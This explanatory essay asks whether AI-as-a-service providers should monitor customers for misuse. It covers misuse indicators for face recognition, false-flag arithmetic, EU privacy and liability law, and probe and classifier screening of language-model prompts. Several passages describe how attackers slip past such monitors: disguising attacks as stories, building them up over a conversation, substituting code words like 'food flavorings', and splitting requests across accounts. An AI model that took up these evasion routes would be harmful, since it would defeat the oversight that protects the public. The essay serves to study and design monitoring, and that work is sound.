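# Should AI service providers monitor their customers for misuse? The argument of Javadi and colleagues

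## Deciding whether a provider should monitor its customers

Artificial intelligence as a service (AIaaS) is the sale of access to ready-made AI models over the internet. The company that runs the service, the provider, keeps the model on its own computers. A customer opens an account, sends the model an input such as a photograph or a paragraph of text, and gets back a result, such as a list of the objects in the photograph or a French translation of the paragraph. Customers usually pay per request and build the results into their own products, whose users may never deal with the provider or know its name. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell AI this way, and customers buy it because training a model takes data, computing power and expertise that most organisations lack.

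The same object recognition service can help one firm run a warehouse and another run video surveillance. In *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'*, Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020) used this example to introduce a question that had received little attention: could providers monitor how customers use their services for signs of misuse, and is there a case for doing so?

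The five authors worked in the computer science department at the University of Cambridge and published the paper at the 2020 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. In what they called an "initial exploration", they outlined a design for a monitoring system and some legal problems with it, but built nothing and ran no experiment. Their funders were a British research council, the university, the insurer Aviva and Microsoft, which paid through a research centre for cloud computing. Microsoft was also one of the three providers whose price lists they examined. The authors disclose the funding, and their conclusion would if anything add to Microsoft's costs, but the funding is still relevant where they reason from a provider's interests.

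Javadi and colleagues don't strictly define misuse. Their examples range from persecution to uses that are merely "controversial". A workable definition covers use that is unlawful, breaks the provider's terms or does serious harm. These categories don't always overlap, since a harmful use may be legal. "Monitoring" can also mean different things. A provider might look only at metadata, such as the time, size and account of a request, or it might look at content, meaning what the customer sends and what the model returns. Most people would find content monitoring far more intrusive.

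### The argument in steps

Javadi and colleagues do not number their premises. Pieced together from different parts of the paper, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Almost anyone can buy AIaaS on demand, and the models are generic, so providers can foresee that some customers will misuse them.
2. Providers profit from selling this access cheaply and at scale.
3. An AIaaS provider plays a more direct part in what the customer's application does than a company that only rents out computing power.
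4. Providers already record transactions in order to bill for them, so they hold some of the data that monitoring needs.
5. So there is a case for providers doing more to monitor how customers use their services.

Javadi and colleagues word their conclusion carefully and never say that providers must monitor. After listing reasons why a provider might hold back, they write that "there is also an argument that AIaaS providers should play a greater role". A few lines later, they write that "one could envisage" providers becoming more proactive.

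The claim about foreseeable misuse holds up well, though the evidence for it in 2020 was thin. Javadi and colleagues mention an attempt to predict people's sexual orientation from photographs, police use of facial recognition on protesters in Hong Kong, and deepfakes that people made with open-source software from Google. They do not show that a customer of a hosted service was behind any of these, and no provider can observe someone who runs open-source software at home. Better examples came later. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex system around Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, in the fall of 2025 for a cyber espionage campaign. Still, a provider can foresee only that some customer will misuse the service, which supports a general precaution but gives no ground for suspecting anyone in particular.

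Profiting from customers is a weaker reason to monitor them than it seems. An electricity company profits from all its customers, including criminals, and few would conclude that it should find out what they plug in. Javadi and colleagues also note in passing that customers profit too, so profit cannot single out the provider. Profit is relevant to cost, since a company that earns money on every request cannot easily claim that it can't afford to check any of them. But pay-per-use pricing also gives the provider a financial reason not to ask questions, because a customer who scans the faces of a whole city every hour brings in a lot of revenue.

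The case for monitoring depends mostly on the provider's direct part in the application. A company that rents out bare servers supplies the machine, and the customer brings the software. With AIaaS, the provider's own model finds the face in each picture. The provider also keeps control of the product after the sale. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, describe how providers use standard contracts to reserve the right to dictate terms of use and to change or withdraw a service at will, while disclaiming legal accountability for what happens through it. (Cobbe and Singh also co-wrote the 2020 paper.) Even if the provider's contribution is as generic as a hammer maker's, the provider, unlike the hammer maker, takes part in every use and can withdraw the product.

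Javadi and colleagues found that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all charged for image services by use. Google, for instance, counted each feature it applied to an image as a separate unit, so detecting both faces and objects in one picture cost more than detecting objects alone. From such records a provider can tell which account made requests, how many, and for which functions, but not why. Two accounts that each sent 40,000 images a day for object detection would get the same bill, even if one sent images of warehouse shelves and the other sent images from street cameras. Javadi and colleagues claim only that billing "may provide a starting point", and they would add misuse indicators, which are measurable features of a customer's usage that suggest a closer look is needed.

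### From being able to look to having to look

Even if the records were much richer, it would not follow that the provider ought to search them. Telephone companies have long logged calls for billing, and hardly anyone thinks this obliges them to listen in for crimes. Nobody can be obliged to do what they are unable to do, so a provider that could not monitor its customers would have no duty to. The billing records remove that excuse, but the duty must have some other basis.

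The argument needs a moral principle that Javadi and colleagues do not state. A plausible one is that anyone who contributes directly to an activity, can foresee serious harm from it and can detect that harm without unreasonable burden should make some effort to detect it. The burden would have to include the loss of privacy to customers and to data subjects, the people the data is about, such as someone whose face appears in an image. This principle completes the argument, but the resulting duty varies in size. A provider of facial recognition would have to do more than a provider of translation, and counting requests would be easier to justify than reading them. Someone who rejects the principle might still accept a weaker one, that a provider should act when somebody reports misuse to it. That would require a complaints address and a person to read the complaints, but no monitoring.

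Javadi and colleagues give "reputation or responsibility" as motives for monitoring, but the two soon lead to different policies. Reputation is a matter of self-interest. Javadi and colleagues imagine the backlash when an unsavoury application carries the label "Powered by" and the provider's name. A provider worried only about this could forbid customers to show the label. It would watch its famous customers and ignore harm that journalists were unlikely to trace, and it might prefer to keep few records, in case they later proved that it should have known. (The paper also mentions watching for customers who try to steal the model, which is self-interest again.) Responsibility is a duty to other people, including the person in surveillance footage who has no account and has never heard of the provider. Concern for reputation gives that person very little protection. Because the paper doesn't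 separate the two motives, readers may expect commercial incentives to protect people more than they are likely to.

Cobbe and colleagues consider how responsibility is divided between the provider and everyone else in the algorithmic supply chain. This chain consists of several organisations, linked by flows of data, that together produce what an AI application does. In their account, responsibility is spread unevenly along the chain. Some companies supply only support that makes no real difference to the outcome. Those that do make a difference are responsible for the aspects they control, but none is responsible for the whole. Power is also uneven, because a provider with many customers depends little on each one, while a customer may have built its business on the provider.

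They also explain why the provider cannot simply take charge. Each company has an "accountability horizon", a point in the chain beyond which it cannot see. It usually knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but not much more. One of their examples is exam-proctoring software that repackages Amazon's facial recognition for sale to universities. Amazon knows the software company and may know of the universities, but it is unlikely to know anything about how a university treats a student whom the software flags.

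Leaving everything to the customer fails for a different reason. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, warned that small firms further down the chain may lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk, and need ways to pass problems back up to the supplier best placed to fix them. The two findings suggest a division of labour. A provider can compare usage across all its accounts, which no customer can do, while a customer knows what its product is for and who uses it. Under this division, the provider would have a duty to monitor, but only a partial one. It would also leave a gap where one company makes the model and another hosts it, as when Amazon or Microsoft sells access to other firms' models. The host may hold the records of use while the maker has a better idea of how the model could be misused.

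### Who is misusing the service

Javadi and colleagues write about misuse by "tenants", their word for customers, but requests made under a customer's name can come from other people.

The customer itself may be responsible for the misuse, as when a firm opens an account to track protesters. The misuse may also come from an honest customer's end users or employees. Cobbe and colleagues mention copywriting software built on GPT-3, OpenAI's text generation model. A subscriber to such software could use it to write fraudulent emails, and the provider would see only the software company's account. Or a thief may have stolen the customer's credentials, the password or secret key that identifies the account, and be making requests at the customer's expense.

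The provider's response should depend on this difference. A customer that set out to cause harm has little claim to further service. A customer whose end user caused the harm can fairly expect a warning and some time to deal with that person, and a customer whose key was stolen needs a new one. The possibility of theft also supports the case for monitoring, because many customers would welcome a provider that spots stolen credentials, much as cardholders welcome a call from the bank about a strange payment.

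### Reasons to hold back, and other ways to go about it

That weakens, but does not remove, one of the reasons Javadi and colleagues give against monitoring, which is that customers may not accept it, perhaps because their work is commercially sensitive. A hospital or a law firm may be glad of an alert about a stolen key and still not want the provider's staff reading its files. The objection is strongest against monitoring content and weakest against monitoring metadata that the provider has to keep for billing anyway. The other reason Javadi and colleagues give is that monitoring could increase the provider's legal liability.

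Javadi and colleagues also name alternatives to monitoring. A provider could consult with applicants and vet their applications before giving access, as some did, or it could require each customer to specify its use and tie the contract to that use. It could also decline to sell. By the time of the paper, Google was withholding facial recognition as a service because of its potential for abuse, and Microsoft had refused to supply it to a police force. Javadi and colleagues set vetting and stated uses aside because the cloud business relies on instant, automatic sign-up. But companies' preference for selling this way doesn't show that monitoring works better than those alternatives.

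Vetting takes place before any harm, and the provider need not look at anyone's data afterwards. But it delays every honest applicant and misses people who lie or whose plans change later. It also does nothing against a dishonest end user or a thief, because the customer who passed the check was genuine. Asking customers to state their intended use is easier than vetting them, though the answer is also easier to fake. A stated use is helpful when combined with records. If an account registered for "warehouse stock" is later used to search for particular faces, the provider has something definite to ask about.

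Later proposals have borrowed "know your customer" checks from banking, where a firm must establish a new client's identity and business. In 2023 Cobbe and colleagues wrote that AI services typically made few if any checks on customers' identities or intentions. They thought such checks could help, but only for one or two steps of the chain, so a provider might know the proctoring company well but know little about the universities.

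Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, considered the idea in June 2026 for cloud companies generally, including those that only rent out hardware. They report an objection that such identity checks are incompatible with other rules, including privacy rules. They see more promise in combining methods. If an automated filter flags possibly dangerous content just as the account's use of computing power jumps, the provider might be justified in inspecting selected logs, unless the activity fits the legitimate purposes of a verified user. Identity checks would then protect honest customers from intrusion, which is a better argument for them than the hope that they will keep criminals out. But Goemans and colleagues, writing six years after the Cambridge paper, are far from recommending governance at the level of the cloud. They say nobody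 has yet investigated in depth whether it is commercially, technically or legally feasible.

### Who decides what is acceptable

Each of these methods checks customers against a standard, and a critic may object that a private company would be setting it. A provider applies a legislature's rules when it looks for illegal use, but its own rules when it looks for breaches of its terms. Cobbe and colleagues describe most customers as facing take-it-or-leave-it contracts in a market that is consolidating around Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The terms of a few firms could then work like regulation across whole industries, even though no legislature voted on them.

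The Pentagon made a version of this objection against Anthropic. According to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026), the dispute began in the fall of 2025 over terms that barred customers from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted the terms to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, and in early 2026 the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, cancelled its contracts and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor. The department referred reporters to a social media post in which Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche maintained that military authority belongs to the president and the department, not to a technology company (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Anthropic agreed that private companies do not make military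 decisions. It later said its two exceptions limited broad areas of use and gave it no role in operations.

The courts have split. On August 27, 2026, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, set aside a designation as "illegal and baseless". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected for the America First Policy Institute that the decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. In a parallel case under a different statute, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the government on September 25, and Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on October 13, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's running case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The full court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit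 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree to rehear the case.

The two sides disagreed about what the contract should allow, and they didn't need monitoring to discover that. The objection is therefore to the terms, which a provider will have whether or not it monitors. A provider that doesn't monitor enforces its terms inconsistently, when a scandal breaks or somebody complains. Monitoring lets it enforce them more consistently, so it matters more who wrote them.

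A provider could avoid the problem by looking only for illegal use. But in a brief supporting Anthropic, two American civil liberties groups argued that existing law does not adequately protect people in the United States from AI surveillance by the government, and that a company's own limits are therefore critical (ACLU and CDT, 2026). If they are right, such a provider would miss some of the uses that worry people most. A short list of excluded uses, which the customer can read before signing, seems a fairer compromise than judging customers case by case, because a customer who dislikes the list can buy elsewhere, though how easily depends on how many other sellers there are.

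## Choosing signals and building indicators of misuse

A provider that has decided which uses to exclude still has to detect them. Javadi and colleagues outline a three-part system for this. Providers already have the first part, the operational monitor, because they use it to keep billing records and help manage the load on their computers. The audit informer collects data from this monitor and from elsewhere in the service, and converts it into a form that a program can analyse, such as a daily count of face searches per account. The misuse detector checks the results against a set of misuse indicators and sends an alert when an account meets one.

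Javadi and colleagues expect an alert to "often only be indicative of possible misuse". But they call the alternative "running blind", which fairly describes a provider that keeps billing records and never analyses them.

### What a provider can look at

The system can use several kinds of information, some of which reveal much more than others. Metadata includes the internet address a request came from and the computing power it used. For a face detection service, the content is the submitted photograph and the returned list of detected faces.

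While turning a customer's input into an output, the provider's software generates by-products that the customer may never receive. One example is a face encoding, a list of numbers that represents a face so that two photographs of the same person yield similar lists. An encoding can be used to pick a person out of a crowd, even though it looks more like metadata than a picture. A provider that deletes the photographs but keeps the encodings has therefore not made its records anonymous.

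Derived data is whatever the provider calculates from the other data. It could be a tidy log, a statistical model of how an account normally behaves, or a Bloom filter, which is a compact record that can show whether an item has probably come up before without storing the item. Some derived data is fairly harmless. For example, a record that an account submitted 8,000 different faces on Tuesday identifies nobody in the pictures. But the provider has to process all 8,000 faces to get that count, and people may object to the processing even if they don't mind the result.

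### Five indicators for faces and objects

Javadi and colleagues illustrate their indicators with face and object recognition. Three of the five indicators point to surveillance of whole populations. The simplest is a high rate of requests for face services, which needs only metadata. Microsoft was already limiting the rate of requests to its face service. But a popular app for sorting holiday photographs would also send many requests.

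A large number of faces in a single image or video suggests that the customer is analysing crowds. Amazon had set a limit of 100 on the faces its service would detect in one image, although Javadi and colleagues could not tell whether concern about surveillance was the reason. Limits like Amazon's and Microsoft's can prevent some misuse without an investigation, but customers can easily get round them by spreading requests over several accounts or cutting a photograph of a crowd into pieces.

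A large number of different faces submitted over a period of time is another sign of population surveillance. To detect it, the provider has to tell faces apart as well as count them. Javadi and colleagues distinguish a lighter version of this monitoring, which uses only the numbers of faces submitted and matched, from one that records and analyses the images. They warn that recording and analysing the images would be more intrusive and harder to justify in law.

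A customer may instead be tracking one person. Repeated attempts to find the same face in many images from different contexts suggest this. To notice the pattern, the provider might have to keep records of the customer's searches and their results.

The remaining indicator is the detection of "black-listed" objects. If a service repeatedly detects placards or violence in a customer's images, the customer may be screening them for protests. The sign is stronger if the customer also looks for faces in the same images. Only a provider that compares records across its services would notice this combination. However, a newspaper sorting its pictures of a demonstration would match the same pattern.

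Javadi and colleagues set no thresholds. It would be hard to say how many requests are too many without knowing what ordinary customers do, and providers are the ones who know. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an undated web page, describes, for example, how the company tracks metrics on users and customers that break its policies and keeps adjusting the rules and thresholds that trigger automatic action or a review.

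### An office door and a street camera

In an invented example, an office door that unlocks for employees and a camera on a shopping street each send a provider 10,000 images a day, with one face in each image. The two accounts have the same request rate and the same bill, but the door's images show 20 different faces and the street camera's show 8,000.

Counting distinct faces separates the two accounts at once. To do it, the provider has to compute an encoding for every face and compare it with the faces that came before, which means holding on to the encodings at least until the day's count is complete. If the customer paid only for face detection, which finds where the faces in a picture are, the provider would be running a more intrusive analysis than the customer ordered. (Whether EU law allows this is a separate problem.)

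The count can also mislead. A museum entrance may show 8,000 faces a day, and the museum may have asked its visitors for permission. A customer following 20 dissidents would have the same count as the office door. The indicator for tracking individuals is meant to catch that customer, but a crude version would also flag the office door, where the system searches for the same 20 employees all day. This is presumably why Javadi and colleagues specify images from different contexts. To check the context, the provider has to examine the background of each image as well as the face, so in this case it can only become more accurate by becoming more intrusive.

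### Looking for unusual behaviour

All five indicators depend on the provider having foreseen the misuse. For unforeseen misuse, Javadi and colleagues suggest anomaly detection, a method from network security, where a sudden change in traffic can reveal an intruder. The provider builds a profile of each customer's usage and looks for departures from it. For example, a customer might start to use face recognition far more than before, or combine face detection with other services for the first time.

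Comparing a customer's current use with its past use should work well against stolen credentials, because a thief is unlikely to use the service as the owner did. It works badly against a customer that has misused the service since it signed up, because its past use already includes the misuse. It will also flag honest firms whose use changes because they have just won a big contract.

The provider can also compare customers with one another. Javadi and colleagues assume that most customers behave appropriately, so a customer whose usage differs from the rest may deserve attention. That assumption is reasonable for a large provider, but an unusual customer may be doing nothing wrong. The Alan Turing Institute's *API Usage Pattern Monitoring* warns that a baseline may not capture the legitimate diversity of customers, and that sophisticated adversaries may disguise their activity as normal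 traffic. A small charity with an odd project could attract more suspicion than a surveillance company, if many similar surveillance companies use the same service.

Comparing accounts can uncover misuse that no single account would reveal. The example in the 2020 paper is an attempt to reconstruct the data behind a model by sending it carefully chosen requests. An attacker may need to coordinate several accounts to do this, and each could look ordinary on its own.

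### The follow-up experiments

In 2021 Javadi, two of the four original co-authors and a new colleague, Chris Norval, tried out two of these ideas in *Monitoring AI Services for Misuse*. The paper also offers a taxonomy that can serve as a checklist for anyone designing an indicator. It covers the source information (metadata or content, and how sensitive), the analysis, and the records the provider keeps (temporary or permanent, and how sensitive). For the analysis, a designer has to say whether the indicator targets a known trait or discovers new patterns, whether it covers one customer or many, how much overhead it adds, how well it works, and how easily a customer could circumvent it. Counting distinct faces would be a trait-based indicator that uses sensitive content and needs sensitive records, at least temporarily.

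The slides for Javadi's (2020) talk, *Usage Pattern Monitoring for the misuse of 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'*, include an earlier version of the taxonomy. That version had no entry for overhead or circumvention, so the team seems to have become more concerned with both later.

In one experiment, the researchers tried to count people by applying clustering, which groups similar items together, to face encodings. If each group contains the encodings of one person, the number of groups is the number of people. Their poster includes a plot in which each individual's encodings lie close together, and they conclude that clustering methods "show promise". However, the poster gives no error rate, and the plot doesn't establish that the method would work on 8,000 strangers on a dark street. Clustering could put two people with similar faces in the same group, or split one person into two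 groups if they appear both with and without sunglasses.

Counting also takes time. In his slides, Javadi compares the computing time of three methods as the list of different faces grows to 1,000. The time axis runs to 12 seconds on one chart and to 2,500 seconds, or about 40 minutes, on the other. Computing time may therefore depend heavily on the provider's counting method.

In the other experiment, the researchers clustered customers by their usage patterns and found that this can reveal both common patterns and outliers. It might show a provider what types of application its customers are running, which would be useful even without any misuse. But in their slides, the researchers list "lack of access to real world data" among the challenges and say they were looking for datasets that resembled requests and responses. Without providers' records, an outside researcher can show that clustering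 finds outliers but not how many of them are misusing the service.

### Why a flag is not proof

That proportion is likely to be low, even for a good test, because most customers are honest. Suppose, with invented figures, that a provider has 100,000 customers and that 50 of them misuse the service. It runs a face count that catches 90% of the misusers and wrongly flags 1% of the honest customers. The face count flags 45 misusers and about 1,000 of the 99,950 honest customers, so only about 4% of the roughly 1,045 flags are correct.

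Now suppose the provider checks those 1,045 accounts for black-listed objects, and this check catches 80% of misusers and wrongly flags 2% of honest customers. If the tests are independent, the check flags 36 misusers and 20 honest customers.

| | All customers | Flagged by the face count | Flagged by both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misusing the service | 50 | 45 | 36 |
| Honest | 99,950 | about 1,000 | about 20 |
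| Share of flags that are correct | | 4% | 64% |

This is a great improvement, and 56 accounts are few enough for people to examine properly. But it misses 14 of the 50 misusers, while the face count alone missed only 5. And since only 64% of the accounts on the list belong to misusers, a provider that cut off all of them would cut off 20 honest customers.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that an honest customer wrongly flagged by the face count is no more likely than any other honest customer to fail the object check. That is doubtful here. A football club that monitors its stadium would submit thousands of different faces and plenty of banners, and would fail both tests for the same innocent reason. If the object check wrongly flags 30% of the honest customers who have already failed the face count, about 300 of them remain beside the 36 misusers, and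 only 11% of the flags are correct. If it wrongly flags all of them, less than 4% of the flags are correct and the provider has gained nothing from the second test. It would be better to combine the face count with a signal unrelated to crowds, such as what the customer said it was building when it signed up.

### Screening requests to language models

Request counts are less informative with a language model, because a single answer may be enough to do harm. Providers have therefore turned to screening the text. The obvious way is to have another language model read every request, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this could double the cost if the checker is as capable as the model it checks. Their study helps answer how much overhead monitoring adds, a question the 2020 paper left to future research.

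Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a tool that needs less computation, the activation probe. As a language model processes a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers, the activations, for each word or piece of a word. These are by-products, like face encodings. A probe is a small program that turns the activations from one layer in the middle of the model into a score. The researchers trained probes on prompts labelled as attacks or harmless, then chose the score above which a probe flags a prompt. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe.

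They looked for prompts in which users request help with cyberattacks. Such prompts are hard to identify because people who defend computers ask similar questions. One of their harmless examples is a question about how the attackers in the 2017 Equifax breach got in. They compared the probe they selected for further experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model they instructed to act as a checker.

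| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 7% | 14% |
| Short attack prompts missed | 9% | 9% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts missed | 3% | 6% |
| Attacks that build up over a conversation missed | 26% | 14% |
| Attacks that another model had disguised as a story missed | 42% | 21% |

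A simple probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts, because one harmful request barely changes the average across hundreds of pages of computer code. The selected probe averages over ten words or word pieces at a time and uses the highest average.

The researchers estimate that a probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as a check by a language model. They also combined the two, accepting the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low and sending the doubtful cases to Flash. In one setting, about 8% of prompts went to Flash, and the combination made fewer errors than either tool alone. They report that such a combination can outperform Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the gain in accuracy may not be real, but the saving matters even if accuracy only stays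 the same. The study covers only cyberattacks and examines only users' prompts, not the model's responses.

In counting errors, Kramár and colleagues weighted a false flag on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. As with customers, this rarity means that most flags would be false. If 100 requests in a million were attacks (an invented figure), the selected probe would catch about 91 of them if they were short, and would wrongly flag about 7,000 harmless requests. An honest customer that sends 10,000 ordinary coding requests a day would collect about 70 flags, and a computer security firm would collect far more. A provider therefore can't judge a customer by a single flag. It would have to use anomaly detection again, checking whether the customer's rate of flags is unusual for its line of business.

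Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a similar arrangement, aimed mainly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe screens all traffic and sends whatever it flags to a stronger check that considers the question and answer together. This helps when a user has told the model to write "food flavorings" in place of the names of dangerous chemicals, since the answer looks harmless by itself. The system adds about 1% to computing costs, compared with 23.7% for the previous version, and in a month of real traffic it refused 0.05% of harmless queries. The stronger check combines a probe with a separate classifier, and Anthropic found that each detects things the other misses, which helps catch more attacks. But this doesn't establish that the two make different mistakes about honest users, which the calculation above requires.

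OpenAI has tried to make its safeguards against biological risks somewhat independent from the start. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company trains the model to refuse dangerous requests separately from training its classifiers, in order to "decorrelate" the safeguards. The same document describes a threat that screening requests one by one can't catch, however cheap it becomes. A user can divide an attack into permissible steps and spread them over several sessions, accounts and products. To find that user, a provider needs the kind of comparison across accounts that Javadi and colleagues had in mind. The low costs that Google DeepMind and Anthropic report are for checking prompts and exchanges, not for storing and comparing months of usage.

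## Finding a legal basis and judging the liability risk

Monitoring customers for misuse may break data protection law, and a provider that finds misuse may take on new liability. Javadi and colleagues discuss both problems under EU law but do not resolve either, and courts and legislators have since changed some of the relevant law.

### Consent from strangers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. It places the main duties on the controller, whoever decides why and how to process the data. A company that only follows a controller's instructions is a processor and has fewer duties. A provider that finds faces in photographs at a customer's request may be only a processor. But the provider itself decides to monitor customers for misuse and chooses the method, so Javadi and colleagues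 think it is probably a controller for the monitoring.

A controller needs a legal basis to process personal data. For most personal data, a provider could try to rely on its "legitimate interests", such as keeping criminals off its service, provided the interests of the people concerned do not override them. But the GDPR prohibits processing special categories of data, which include health data, political opinions and biometric data used to identify someone uniquely, unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. Javadi and colleagues think explicit consent from the data subjects is probably the only exception open to a provider that monitors.

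The provider can't tell which images contain sensitive data until it has processed them, so Javadi and colleagues suggest that it may have to treat large amounts of data as if all of it were sensitive. It would then need explicit consent from the people in the pictures, but it is unlikely to be able to find out who they are without processing the pictures first.

The customer might collect the consent instead, since it knows where its camera is. A museum, for example, could ask its visitors at the door. But a customer that is secretly following dissidents will not ask them to consent to a check that could expose it, so consent would be easier to get for customers that are less likely to be misusing the service.

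### Does counting faces identify anyone?

The dilemma affects only some monitoring. Javadi and colleagues note that aggregated figures, such as the rate at which an account uses a service, are unlikely to be personal data. An IP address is often personal data, but it isn't normally sensitive, so the provider doesn't need explicit consent.

According to the GDPR's preamble, a photograph of a face counts as biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that allow unique identification or authentication. The ban then applies if the purpose is to uniquely identify a person. Detecting 60 faces in a picture does not identify any of the people in it.

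Counting distinct faces over a day, the test that distinguished the office door from the street camera, is harder to classify. To avoid counting the same shopper twice, the provider's software must recognise that shopper among thousands of others, though the provider could argue that it never learns a name and keeps only a total. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, considered a similar case in its 2020 guidelines on video devices. It treats storing facial templates to notice when a shopper returns as unique identification, even if the shop only wants to show that person more advertisements. The guidelines do not bind courts, and a count deleted every night is less intrusive than an advertising profile. Still, a cautious provider would assume that it needs an exception for as long as it compares the encodings.

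Applied to the five indicators in the 2020 paper, these rules give roughly the following results.

| Indicator | What the provider processes | Is an exception for sensitive data needed? |
|---|---|---|
| High request rate | Metadata | No |
| Many faces in one image | The image, or the number of faces found in it | Probably not |
| Many different faces over time | Encodings, compared with one another | Probably |
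| Repeated searches for one person | Encodings, matched to a particular face | Yes |
| Black-listed objects | Images, perhaps of a protest | Possibly |

The last row concerns political opinions rather than biometrics. A picture of someone holding a placard may reveal that person's opinions, and a provider that searches for placards is looking for such pictures.

### More controllers than the paper expected

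Cobbe and Singh, two of Javadi's co-authors, took the point about controllers further in *Artificial Intelligence as a Service* (2021). They argued that providers are often joint controllers with their customers for parts of the ordinary service, even if they don't monitor anyone. If so, a provider can't avoid a controller's duties by declining to monitor, although monitoring would still need its own legal basis.

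Regulators have been more cautious. The UK's data protection regulator, in ICO's *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain*, says that who counts as a controller depends on how the processing works in practice, and not necessarily on the contract. It thinks the developer of a closed model and those who build on it may often be joint controllers. The French regulator decides case by case, and CNIL's *Determining the legal qualification of AI system providers* says a provider may be a processor when it develops a system on a customer's behalf. Juliussen (2026), in *The AIaaS component*, adds that a provider which reuses personal data from its service to develop models may need a separate legal basis and may become a controller. The same may apply to reusing the data to look for misuse, which is a more public-spirited purpose but still the provider's own.

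In December 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on a company's responsibility for sensitive data supplied by a user. An anonymous user of Russmedia's Romanian online marketplace had posted an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and contact details. The Court of Justice of the European Union, or CJEU (2025), held that the marketplace was a controller of the personal data in the advertisement, because the data reached the public only through its site. According to eucrim's *ECJ Strengthened Data Protection on Online Marketplaces*, the operator must therefore identify advertisements that contain sensitive data before publication and check whether the advertiser is the person described. If someone else placed the advertisement, the operator must check whether the person described has expressly consented, and must refuse the advertisement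 if there is no consent and no other exception applies.

This is a problem for the consent dilemma, because the Court expects an operator to find sensitive data before it knows whether anyone has consented. Some searching must therefore be lawful without prior consent, at least when it is meant to protect the people in the data. An AI provider could try to extend that reasoning to misuse, but only to a limited extent, because Russmedia's marketplace displayed its advertisements publicly, while a face recognition service normally returns its results to one customer. The duty to keep sensitive data from being published unlawfully is also narrower than the task of working out what a customer is doing.

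### The attraction of playing dumb

The liability problem begins with the hosting exemption, which in 2020 was Article 14 of the E-Commerce Directive. This article protected a service from liability for illegal material it stored for its users, as long as the service did not know the material was illegal or removed it quickly once it knew.

Monitoring could endanger this protection in two ways. The exemption covers only services that play a neutral, passive role, and a court might decide that a provider that monitors its customers is too active to qualify. Even a provider that did qualify might discover something illegal, and it would then have to act or lose the protection. Javadi and colleagues suspected that providers might prefer to "play dumb". They also noted that the Court was considering a case that might clarify the law.

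The Court decided that case, brought by a music producer against YouTube, in June 2021. The CJEU (2021) held that YouTube did not play an active role merely by using software to detect videos that might infringe copyright. The Court reasoned that companies that try to combat infringement would otherwise lose the exemption. It also held that general awareness of illegal use does not remove the exemption, because the knowledge must concern specific illegal acts or material.

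That greatly reduces the danger from misuse indicators. If only 4% of flags are correct, as in the earlier invented example, the provider can't conclude from a flag that a particular customer is doing something illegal, though it might be able to after a thorough review of the account. The Court confirmed that a company can acquire the relevant awareness through an investigation it began itself, and that the test is whether a diligent business should have recognised the illegality. A provider that collects hundreds of strong flags on one account and never reviews it would therefore risk liability.

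Ignorance can be risky too. In the same ruling, the Court listed factors that suggest a platform is deliberately helping its users infringe copyright. One is that the platform knows or ought to know, in a general sense, about infringement on its service but fails to take the measures expected of a reasonably diligent operator. A platform found to be deliberately helping loses the exemption. This reasoning comes from copyright law, so it would not automatically apply to the case of a customer that tracks protesters, but it makes remaining ignorant of misuse less safe than it looked in 2020.

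The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, replaced these parts of the directive. Article 6 keeps the hosting exemption on much the same conditions. Under Article 7, which is new, a service does not lose the exemption "solely because" it voluntarily investigates illegal content, provided it does so diligently and in good faith. The provider must still act on what it finds. Article 7 refers only to illegal content and compliance with the law, so a provider can't be sure that it covers searches for lawful uses that break only the provider's own terms, such as a ban on crowd surveillance.

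Under Article 8, which continues an older ban, governments and courts cannot impose a general obligation on these services to monitor what they transmit or store, or to actively look for signs of illegal activity. Companies may still monitor voluntarily.

A CJEU judgment of July 2026 complicates the question of liability for providers that vet their customers. The Italian communications regulator had fined Google €750,000 over YouTube videos that promoted gambling. According to the CJEU's *Multimedia platforms* (2026), a press release, Google had reviewed the channel's theme, some of its videos and their metadata before agreeing to share advertising revenue with its creator. The Court held that such a review gives a platform specific knowledge of a channel's essential content, so the platform cannot claim the liability exemption for that channel. This holds even if the review is automated,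 according to the full text, which a German law firm reprinted in kanzlei.biz's *EuGH* (2026). But the Court distinguished this kind of review from the standard checks that YouTube runs on all videos, and repeated that detection tools alone do not make a service active.

If the same approach applied to AI services, a program that scans every account would endanger the exemption less than a careful study of one customer's application before signing a contract. That would be odd, since vetting applicants is one of the less intrusive alternatives to monitoring. But the analogy is loose, because Google was choosing business partners to share revenue with, while an AI provider that vets an applicant is usually deciding whether to sell to it.

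### Is an AI service a host at all?

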